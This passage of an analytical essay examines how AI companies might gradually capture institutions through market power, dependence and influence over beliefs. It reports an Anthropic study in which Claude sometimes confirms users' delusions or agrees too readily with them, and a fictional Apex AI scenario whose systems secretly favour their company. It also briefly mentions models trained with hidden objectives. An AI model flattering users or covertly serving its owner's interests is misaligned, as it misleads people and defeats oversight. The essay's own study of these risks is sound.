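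Suppose, though, that the summaries caused the whole difference between the click rates, 8 per cent with a summary and 15 per cent without. About 18 per cent of the searches in Pew's data produced a summary, so the average click rate would be 0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 15 = 13.7 per cent, about 8 per cent lower than with no summaries. If half of all searches produced a summary, the rate would be 23 per cent lower. A newspaper that depends on advertising would notice either loss, and the larger one could lead to job cuts.

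Some publishers have sold access to their work instead. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, but licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Such deals give newspapers money they need, but a newspaper might lose that income if it angered a company it reports on. AI companies have less reason to pay small local papers, which have less to sell.

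Publishers have more trouble bargaining with Google, because they need its search engine to find readers. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025, claiming that the company made publishers supply material for AI summaries in order to appear in search. In December, the European Commission opened an investigation into similar complaints. Google says its summaries help people discover a wider range of sites. If the complaints are right, publishers depend on Google much as the agency depends on the supplier it cannot afford to leave.

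### Can users switch to another assistant?

A user who distrusts one assistant can open another within seconds, and competing assistants often disagree. In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude rated only 25 per cent of the encyclopedia articles neutral, compared with 87 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek. A journalist who put the same question to several models could notice that one always left something out. Competition also gives AI companies a reason to avoid an obvious slant, since businesses that want a neutral tool can buy one elsewhere. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without its political instructions.

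Switching assistants works best against answers that look wrong. Someone whose assistant never mentions an argument has no reason to look for it elsewhere, and a second assistant may omit it too if the two models hold similar views. Most people also keep the default, as three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment had done. Switching is even harder for an official whose ministry has bought one assistant for all its staff, because security rules may forbid pasting government documents into a rival's product.

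## Does reliance on AI weaken a society's ability to notice and correct errors?

An official who can use only one assistant depends on other people, such as colleagues, journalists, academics or strangers on a public forum, to notice when it is wrong. If those people also rely on AI, they may check less often, lose the skill of checking or make the same mistakes. This could happen even if no AI's owner slanted its answers. It would still help anyone trying to capture an institution, because errors in their favour would last longer.

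### Why good advice can shrink public knowledge

A lot of public knowledge is a by-product of people working on their own problems. For example, a programmer who fixes an unusual bug to get her software working may post the solution online. Thousands of others may use it, but she gains almost nothing from sharing it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to this public knowledge when AI solves people's problems for them.

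In one economic model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without the general knowledge. People who study their own case also add a little to what everyone knows. When AI gives them good advice about their case, they study it less. Each person is better off at first, but together they add less to general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world keeps changing.

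Acemoglu and colleagues measure this stock by its precision, X, which is high when people's shared picture of the world is accurate. From one generation to the next it changes as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + C) + D

where C is the generation's contribution and D is how much the world changes. Suppose D is 0.25. If every generation contributes 2, a stock of 2 stays at 2. If AI advice halves the contribution, the stock settles at about 1.56. If contributions stop altogether, it falls to 0.67 after four generations and continues towards zero.

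Contributions could dwindle to nothing because effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge, and less effort shrinks the stock of knowledge further. How far the decline goes depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X², while people's actual effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is 2, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter but actual effort only to a half, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, actual effort drops to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

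If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces the stock of knowledge but does not trap society at zero. If it is above 4, a society keeps its knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the starting level needed, and beyond a certain accuracy knowledge collapses from any starting level, leaving people with excellent advice about their own cases but without the general knowledge they need to use it.

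An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition. Economists usually find that a 1 per cent rise in wages changes hours worked by well under 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that compulsory training, as in medicine, stops effort from falling far. Unpaid contributions to a website could be much more elastic, since nobody has to make them. Even without a collapse, at elasticities below 4, long-run welfare in the model falls once AI becomes accurate enough.

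The basic version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge stops falling before it reaches zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the generations in the model never overlap. Real communities include older people who learned without AI and can teach the young, which she argues would change the main results about stability. A policy summary from the MIT Stone Center nevertheless recommends a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy, which is drastic given that nobody has yet observed a collapse.

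The closest real evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. The average quality of posts hardly changed, though it should have risen if people had only stopped asking trivial questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar declines in the reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

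Many of the missing questions have presumably moved into private chats with AI. The company running the AI can see which problems are common and which answers failed, but the public and rival developers cannot.

### Feedback between users and AI models

Knowledge can also decay if people keep contributing but count the same evidence twice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of users and one AI model that all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Users make their own observations and consult the AI model, which bases its answer on what users believe. They treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own views. For example, a user who suspects that a tax destroys jobs becomes more confident when the AI model repeats her suspicion, and the AI model then learns from her increased confidence.

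The group is certain to end up with a false belief if

number of users × a × b > 1

where a is the weight the AI model gives each user's belief and b is the weight each user gives the AI model's answer. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an AI model that learns from a million people gives each of them very little weight. The equations also leave out other sources of correction. Developers can train AI models on problems with checkable answers, and users can look things up or talk to each other.

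Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three updates to the models, as one would expect if each new version had learned from users' earlier messages. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

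Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People who raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot may still hold opinions as varied as before. The study gives a reason to investigate the loop, but it does not show that false beliefs are becoming entrenched.

### Similar ideas and shared mistakes

AI can narrow the range of ideas even without a feedback loop, if many people draw on the same few systems. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* used the term "knowledge collapse" before Acemoglu and colleagues did, for language models' tendency to produce output near the centre of their training data. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote short stories, some of them with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

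A society's ability to catch errors depends on whether its AI systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a false figure in a report. All three will miss it once in 1,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they rely on AI systems that miss the same false figures.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, which would make every good model look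 wrong in the same way. Still, the results suggest that asking a second AI assistant is a weaker check than asking a second, independent expert.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, gives some theoretical support for keeping AI systems separate. In its formal model, replacing several specialised systems with one general system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

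*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) lists seven threats, including "belief homogenization" and "belief reinforcement", in which an assistant hardens a user's existing views by agreeing with them. The story experiment gives some support to the homogenization threat, though it concerned fiction, not political beliefs. Evidence for belief reinforcement comes from records of real conversations.

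### Disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort a person's view of reality if Claude confirms a delusion or invents information.

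One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and a stronger version rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on such a short scale.

| Type of potential distortion | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that a government plot is targeting the user | 1 in 1,300 |
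| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions in life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic reports that mild cases of each type were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, it also found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. This may be an underestimate, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report what they did. Rates of moderate or severe potential were highest for relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for society and culture and below 1 per cent for software development.

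Most of the examples concern partners, families and personal crises, and users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, so these figures do not show that Claude is changing anyone's politics. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, which fits the threat of belief reinforcement.

Users do not reliably report disempowering conversations. They gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted gave lower ratings, but those who had acted on a false belief still gave high ones. A developer that trained its assistant to maximise approval could therefore unintentionally make such errors more common. In a test on 360 invented prompts, Anthropic's standard system for scoring Claude's answers during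 training neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. Users may also have complained less about basic mistakes as newer models made fewer of them, which would make moderate and severe cases a larger share of the sample.

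### Losing the skill to check

People can lose a skill without becoming less able to run their own lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who gets GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars. Losing a skill matters more when people need it to notice that the machine is wrong.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students in Turkey a chatbot to use while practising mathematics. These students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in an exam that everyone took without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes in a summary of such trials that a version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm.

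Other randomised trials had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) tested 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had received AI help did worse once they had to work alone and gave up more often. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with AI help understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at finding bugs, and they had not worked significantly faster.

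How people use AI seems to matter more than how often. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's later performance depended less on how often they had asked for help than on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes from earlier work that assistants that hold back answers can prevent losses, but have not yet left people better off than practising without AI. However, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

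All these studies concern people who are still learning. The best-known evidence about experts comes from a study of hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the hospitals introduced it, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to reading this as a loss of skill: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the average number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

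*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) directly tested people's ability to spot false news. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. Accuracy was 21 per cent higher with the chatbot's help. But accuracy on the new items, judged straight after the chats, was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start. Accuracy at the beginning of each session, before any help, did not change significantly, so participants may have been tired or less careful after a chat rather than less able in a lasting way.

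There is fairly good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but only thin evidence that it makes experts lose one. Even if experts keep their skills, an institution could run short of them as the older ones retire. Its trainees might have produced good work with AI for years without learning to tell when the AI was wrong, and that gap would not show in their work until the AI made a mistake.

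### When AI corrects people's mistakes

AI can also help people give up false beliefs. Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot answer their particular reasons, which few human fact-checkers have time to research and do. Rani and colleagues report that the chatbot's answers reduced belief in the theory by 22 per cent and that the effect lasted. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without using facts that contradicted the theory.

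The 21 per cent improvement in Rani's experiment is another example, though the test favoured the chatbot. The researchers began with 55 news items and removed the six that their system misjudged. They therefore measured how much people gain from a checker that is right about every item in the test. On the other six, the chatbot might have persuaded people to abandon correct answers.

AI also lets people do work that normally takes specialist training. *Brainrot* describes a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, in which those with access to AI did better on data science tasks. A local journalist could use such help to examine a council's accounts, and an understaffed regulator could use it to check a company's calculations. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) think AI could do more than any earlier technology to improve how people form beliefs, but they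 do not expect this to happen by default.

These benefits last only while the assistant is available and accurate. They are also weakest where capture is a concern, because an assistant is a poor check on the company that owns it. The journalist examining the council's accounts has less reason to worry about who owns the assistant than one investigating an AI company.

### Who produces knowledge about AI

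Companies build most of the leading AI systems and do a growing share of the research on them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) traced this shift in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, and Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* gives more recent figures for AI models.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | Ahmed and colleagues |
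| Notable new AI models | 60% (2023) | nearly 90% (2024) | *AI Index Report 2025* |
| Papers at leading AI conferences (at least one industry co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Jobs taken by new AI PhDs | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) | Ahmed and colleagues |

Universities still produce more of the most-cited research than companies do, according to the Stanford report, but many of their researchers have received industry funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla looked at AI professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

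A funder can influence what the public learns without anyone falsifying a result. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola was supporting a group of scientists who emphasised exercise over diet as the answer to obesity. Exercise is good for people, and researchers could be honest in every study of it. But if enough money goes to research on exercise, the public will hear less about sugary drinks.

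An AI company might offer free computing time for studies of whether its assistant refuses to help build weapons. Those studies are important and might embarrass the company, but researchers who wanted to study whether ministries can still do their work without the assistant would probably have to find money elsewhere. Officials who later searched the literature would find plenty about dangerous requests and little about dependence, and they might conclude that dependence was a minor problem.

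Funding does not determine every finding, however. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge support from a research initiative backed by Nvidia and Amazon, yet their hypothesis is unfavorable to AI. Two of the four researchers behind *Who's in Charge?* worked for Anthropic when they wrote it, and Shen and Tamkin were also there when they did their study of software engineers. Companies do publish unwelcome results, but outsiders cannot tell how many others they have withheld.

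Some of the most useful measurements can come only from AI companies. Only Anthropic could count disempowering conversations across all of Claude's users, compare them with users' ratings, or test the scoring system it uses to train Claude. WildChat is public, but it covers only one website that people used to reach OpenAI's models. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations, so another AI company could repeat the count on its own users, but independent researchers would need a company to give them access to its conversations.

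## How could these gains add up to control without a physical breakthrough?

Market power, lobbying, government dependence and influence over beliefs each give a company only partial control over institutions. Together they could give it full control, because institutions already command large numbers of people and machines. When a minister signs an order for a new power line, builders carry it out and police officers remove anyone who blocks the site. A company that can reliably get such orders signed can direct these people's work without employing them or inventing anything.

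Suppose a company wants priority for its data centres whenever a region runs short of electricity. It supplies the grid operator's planning software under a contract with a heavy fee for leaving early, and it owns enough of the operator's shares to choose two directors. It also funds candidates for the regional assembly who welcome data centres. Officials rely on its forecasting system, which predicts that shortages will be rare. The assembly then grants the priority. The company has used contracts, shareholder votes, political funding and officials' trust in its forecasts, none of which required a physical breakthrough. If a hospital later objects, a court will enforce the rule as it would any other.

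The company's power lasts only while officials, judges and police officers treat the rule as binding, and the assembly can repeal it. To keep control, the company needs each of its advantages to make the others harder to remove. For instance, its forecasts might keep the assembly from noticing the harm, and the exit fee might deter the operator from buying better forecasts.

### The economy, culture and the state

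The gradual disempowerment thesis is the best-known account of how such advantages could reinforce each other. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 to distinguish a slow loss of human influence from a sudden AI takeover. Like Drago and Laine, they argue that companies and governments have served people partly because they depended on them. They apply the same reasoning to culture, which people have had to create and pass on. If AI systems can replace people at a lower cost, organisations that keep relying on people will fall behind. People could therefore lose influence without anyone intending it.

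Normally people can use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can have the state restrain a company, and journalists can expose a corrupt minister. This becomes harder if all three come to depend on AI. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and media. People who talk to AI assistants all day may come to see AI in government as normal. A government that depends on revenue from AI has a reason to loosen the rules, and looser rules raise the companies' profits.

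In this account, even the owners of AI companies could end up with little influence. But 80,000 Hours points out that the same process could disempower most people while leaving a few with extremely concentrated power, which is the outcome that matters for capture. In Hadshar's simpler description of the links, wealth buys political influence, and people who cannot see what is happening cannot stop others from amassing wealth.

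*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral would begin with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Distorted values would lead to bad politics, then to bad economic regulation, faster AI adoption and more distortion. The paper's claim that social media algorithms have already shifted election results goes beyond the better evidence. In the experiment on X, for example, the feed changed people's opinions on several issues but not their party loyalties. The spiral could just as well begin with money, since a company can fund a campaign before it has changed anyone's values.

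*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible outcome around 2049. Elections still take place, but representatives only approve recommendations from AI systems that people cannot understand. Governments keep responding to visible emergencies and neglect the slow loss of people's economic role. The scenario assumes artificial general intelligence, so it is a poor guide to what present systems could do. However, an agency that rents an AI system and has no staff able to check it is in a similar position today, on a much smaller scale.

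### Accumulative risk

Small losses can also do more damage together than separately. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, under which many less severe AI-caused disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, under which one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal, causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

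Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen. An AI system causes a local disturbance, which spreads to other systems that depend on that AI. These effects interact and reinforce one another. Past a critical threshold, a small shock can abruptly change the whole system. For example, one trading program's error might set off others, and the resulting crash might bring down a government that had already lost the public's trust.

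Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of global wealth, and AI-generated misinformation has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents countries from responding together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

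One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply is only partly convincing, because the world recovered from the pandemic, and connections between countries also let them help each other. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, but accepts that researchers still need to develop and validate models of the feedback between these harms.

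Capture could build up in the same way as Kasirzadeh's scenario, but that scenario ends in chaos, whereas a company that had captured a government would want basic services to keep running. The trigger could also be much milder than a cyberattack. In a recession, for instance, a government might hand its benefits system to the only company able to run it cheaply, and then find that it could not take the system back.

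### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar's fictional scenario combines most of these mechanisms in one country. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. This starts an intelligence feedback loop, and capabilities rise very quickly. Competitors, including some in China, begin the same process within months. The US government fears that China will use its industrial strength to overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats. It also provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

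By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment has risen. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military AI, infrastructure and redistribution. Only people with direct connections to the council or the leading companies can use the most advanced AI. The president tries to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI, which would give one company 60 per cent of the compute behind American AI systems. The attempt fails because of forecasts and AI advisers, as described earlier. The council's systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect this.

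By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. News analysis and government briefings also pass through these systems, so it is nearly impossible for anyone to get an unbiased picture. This gives the executives so much influence over the council that they don't need to seize it openly, though they could.

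Some of these events require runaway AI progress, meaning a feedback loop strong enough to put its owner far ahead. Others could happen with AI like today's, or without any AI.

| Step | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly | Runaway AI progress | Automated research must keep producing large gains |
| The government creates a secret council and gives Apex three seats | No AI advance | Governments can make this political decision at any time |
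| Apex supplies the council's software and advisers | Today's kind of AI | The Pentagon has already relied on a single company's model |
| AI companies provide most federal tax revenue | Runaway AI progress | AI must replace much of the workforce within a few years |
| Only insiders can use the best AI | No AI advance | A developer can choose its customers |
| Forecasts and AI advisers help save the merger | Today's kind of AI | Chatbots can already persuade, and officials can already misjudge a forecast |
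| AI systems favour Apex without anyone detecting it | Runaway AI progress | Apex's systems must be far more advanced than the auditors' |
| The US economy triples while others stagnate | Runaway AI progress, and probably new robots | Such growth needs many more goods as well as more software |
| Apex and Paradox systems draft proposals and filter information | Today's kind of AI | Language models can already draft and summarise documents |

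Apex is so hard to dislodge because of the steps that need runaway progress. Without them, Apex would have a third of the seats on a powerful council and a contract for the council's software. The president could ask a rival with a comparable model for a second forecast, and most tax revenue would still come from people. Apex might still get its merger approved, and repeated decisions like that would amount to capture of the council, but Apex would struggle to control what the whole country learned.

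Hidden favouritism already exists in a weak form, as researchers have trained models with secret objectives, but according to 80,000 Hours these are still very basic and easy to detect. Tripling the economy is the least gradual part of the story. Doing so in the six years from 2029 would require growth of about 20 per cent a year, and even AI that could do all office work would not build the necessary factories and power stations.

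The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has published AI scenarios, believes institutions could change a great deal without runaway AI progress. It expects even current AI, if widely used, to alter work and reshape cultural institutions. It also warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and others who control AI supply chains, but thinks many people underestimate how strongly society may resist.

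### A small model of the feedback

A simple model can show why the starting point matters so much when wealth and control of information reinforce each other. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let E be a group's share of a country's resources and K the share of public information that passes through its systems. In each period they change by

change in E = E × [aK(1 − E) − c(1 − K)]

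change in K = K(1 − K)(bE − d)

- a is how much control of information helps the group gain resources.
- b is how much resources help it gain control of information.
- c is the strength of correction by competitors, courts and voters. The equation multiplies it by 1 − K because people can only correct what they learn about from other sources.
- d is how quickly people drift away to those other sources.

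Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0.05, and the group starts with 20 per cent of resources and 40 per cent of information. The bracket in the first equation is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036. The group's share of resources rises by 0.2 × 0.036, or 0.7 percentage points. Its share of information rises by 1.2 points, and both gains make the next ones larger.

| Starting shares (resources, information) | c | After one period | Later |
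|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40% | 0.1 | 20.7%, 41.2% | The group has over half of all resources after 16 periods |
| 8%, 20% | 0.1 | 7.8%, 19.8% | Both shares shrink towards zero |
| 20%, 40% | 0.4 | 17.1%, 41.2% | Resources keep shrinking; information rises for six periods, then falls |
| 33%, 58% | 0.4 | 31.6%, 60.9% | Resources fall for three periods, then grow again |

When c is 0.1, neither share changes if the group has 10 per cent of resources and 27 per cent of information. If both shares rise slightly from there, they keep growing, and if both fall slightly, they keep shrinking. This point lies on a boundary between groups that eventually take over and those that fade. A group can make up for having fewer resources by controlling more information, so the boundary is not a fixed percentage. A group that starts with 8 per cent of resources fades if it has 20 per cent of information at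 the start but takes over if it has 40 per cent.

Society can still reverse the group's growth after the boundary is crossed if it responds more strongly. Raising c to 0.4 at the start is enough. In the last row of the table, the same response comes after the group has grown for ten periods and holds 33 per cent of resources and 58 per cent of information. It fails because too little information reaches people from elsewhere, though raising c to 1 would still work. The point of no return is when a society's strongest available response becomes too weak, and a society with better courts and newspapers reaches it later.

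*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of how people or organisations lose the ability to adapt when AI explores problems for them. If AI takes over more than a critical share of the exploring, this ability falls to zero from any starting level. Below that share, a capable organisation can keep its ability, but one whose ability has fallen below a certain minimum continues to decline.

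Nobody has measured a, b, c or d, and other values could make takeover much easier or impossible. The equations also leave out rival groups competing for the same customers and readers. Twenty per cent of a large country's resources is far more than any AI company has. With the values in the first row, a group with 1 per cent of resources would eventually fade even if half of all public information passed through its systems.

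### Could a company outgrow the rest of the world?

A company that became rich enough might be able to ignore institutions instead of influencing them. If its output grows by a fraction g each year and everyone else's grows by r, the ratio between the two is multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r) each year. An actor with 1 per cent of world output starts at a ratio of 1 to 99, so it reaches half of world output after t years, where

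((1 + g)/(1 + r))^t = 99

If the actor grows by 30 per cent a year and everyone else by 3 per cent, this takes about 20 years. If the actor grows by only 10 per cent a year, this takes about 70 years.

Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, but its $680 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the world's $110 trillion output. That overstates its share, because the revenue includes the cost of goods that other companies made. An actor that started at 1 per cent of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year would produce about $200 trillion a year after two decades, almost twice what the world produces now.

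Few things grow that fast for that long. *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, a study of national growth rates, finds that periods of extremely rapid growth tend to be short and to end with growth returning to the world average. If the actor's 30 per cent growth lasted only ten years, the actor would have about 9 per cent of world output. It would still be a huge company with plenty of money for lobbying, but it could not ignore everyone else.

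Some economies have pulled far ahead of others before. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in that period. He argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could make growth speed up, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce still more output. The largest economy would then keep pulling further ahead.

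Davidson calls the post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* speculative and considers several objections. If the other countries traded with each other, they would grow as one large economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. They could also copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did while catching up with the United States. Davidson thinks this is the strongest objection and that only a large, coordinated effort could prevent copying. A LessWrong commenter on the post replies that leaks would largely stop once AI systems did the sensitive work, since no people would know the secrets. That would also remove the check that employees provide.

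Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might protect by lobbying for favourable rules and making the government too reliant on its services. It would then have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. In his example, the company gets $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that faster doubling had become more plausible to him if AI first improved its own software very rapidly.

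Machines that copy themselves within a month would be a physical breakthrough, so this route falls outside gradual capture. Official forecasts also barely cover it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to perform all human tasks would cause explosive growth, but it analyses more specialised AI instead.

### Chips, electricity and workers

Without self-copying machines, a fast-growing AI company would have to wait for equipment that other companies make. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists argued that energy, chip supplies and the time it takes to build data centres would limit growth. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

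Gas turbines, which many power stations use to generate electricity, are one example. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, reports that three manufacturers dominate the market for large turbines, that most order books are full for the next five years, and that deliveries can take up to seven. As a gas producer, ADNOC has an interest in describing demand for gas power as strong, but one would expect long waits with so few suppliers. A company growing by 30 per cent a year would be more than six times larger after a seven-year wait. It could use solar power or more efficient chips instead, but it would still need land, grid connections, chips made with ASML's machines, and electricians, who could bargain as hard as the dockworkers did.

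Shortages would slow capture much less than they would slow growth. A company does not need a new power station to lobby a committee or change its assistant's system prompt, and it can draft amendments using the hardware that already serves its customers. Shortages may even help established companies, because newcomers cannot compete if those companies have already reserved the chips and turbines. But shortages also give suppliers power over the AI company. If Apex depended on TSMC for chips and on three manufacturers for turbines, it would have to bargain with them before expanding.

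### Police, courts and property law

A company's wealth consists largely of claims that a state enforces. Shares, patents, contracts and bank deposits are worth little if the courts refuse to uphold them. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. Neither government needed better technology than the company it acted against. An AI company would also be easy to find, because its data centres are large, cannot move and need a lot of electricity from the grid.

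A company without its own armed forces cannot defy a determined government for long. Davidson assumes that a company trying to outgrow the world would have to lobby hard against intervention, since the government would have strong national security reasons to stop it. State power is much less of an obstacle to a company that has captured the government. Such a company mainly needs to influence the people who write the laws that police and judges enforce. The police will then protect its data centres and the courts will enforce its contracts against everyone else, so a strong state is more valuable to capture, even though it makes institutions harder to outgrow.

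Hadshar doubts that existing safeguards would keep up with AI. She told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that vast AI workforces might let someone get around them. Over a four-year presidential term, a company growing 3 per cent a year becomes 13 per cent larger, while one growing 30 per cent a year nearly triples. But a judge can suspend a government order or a merger within days, long before ruling on the whole case. Speed also helps a company less when it needs other people's approval, because a council that receives a thousand AI-written proposals can still take a month to approve one.

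A company would also have to keep its influence through changes of government. A new minister with no ties to it could undo years of lobbying, unless the company was already as hard to replace as the supplier of the tax authority's software.

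## What pushes back against capture?

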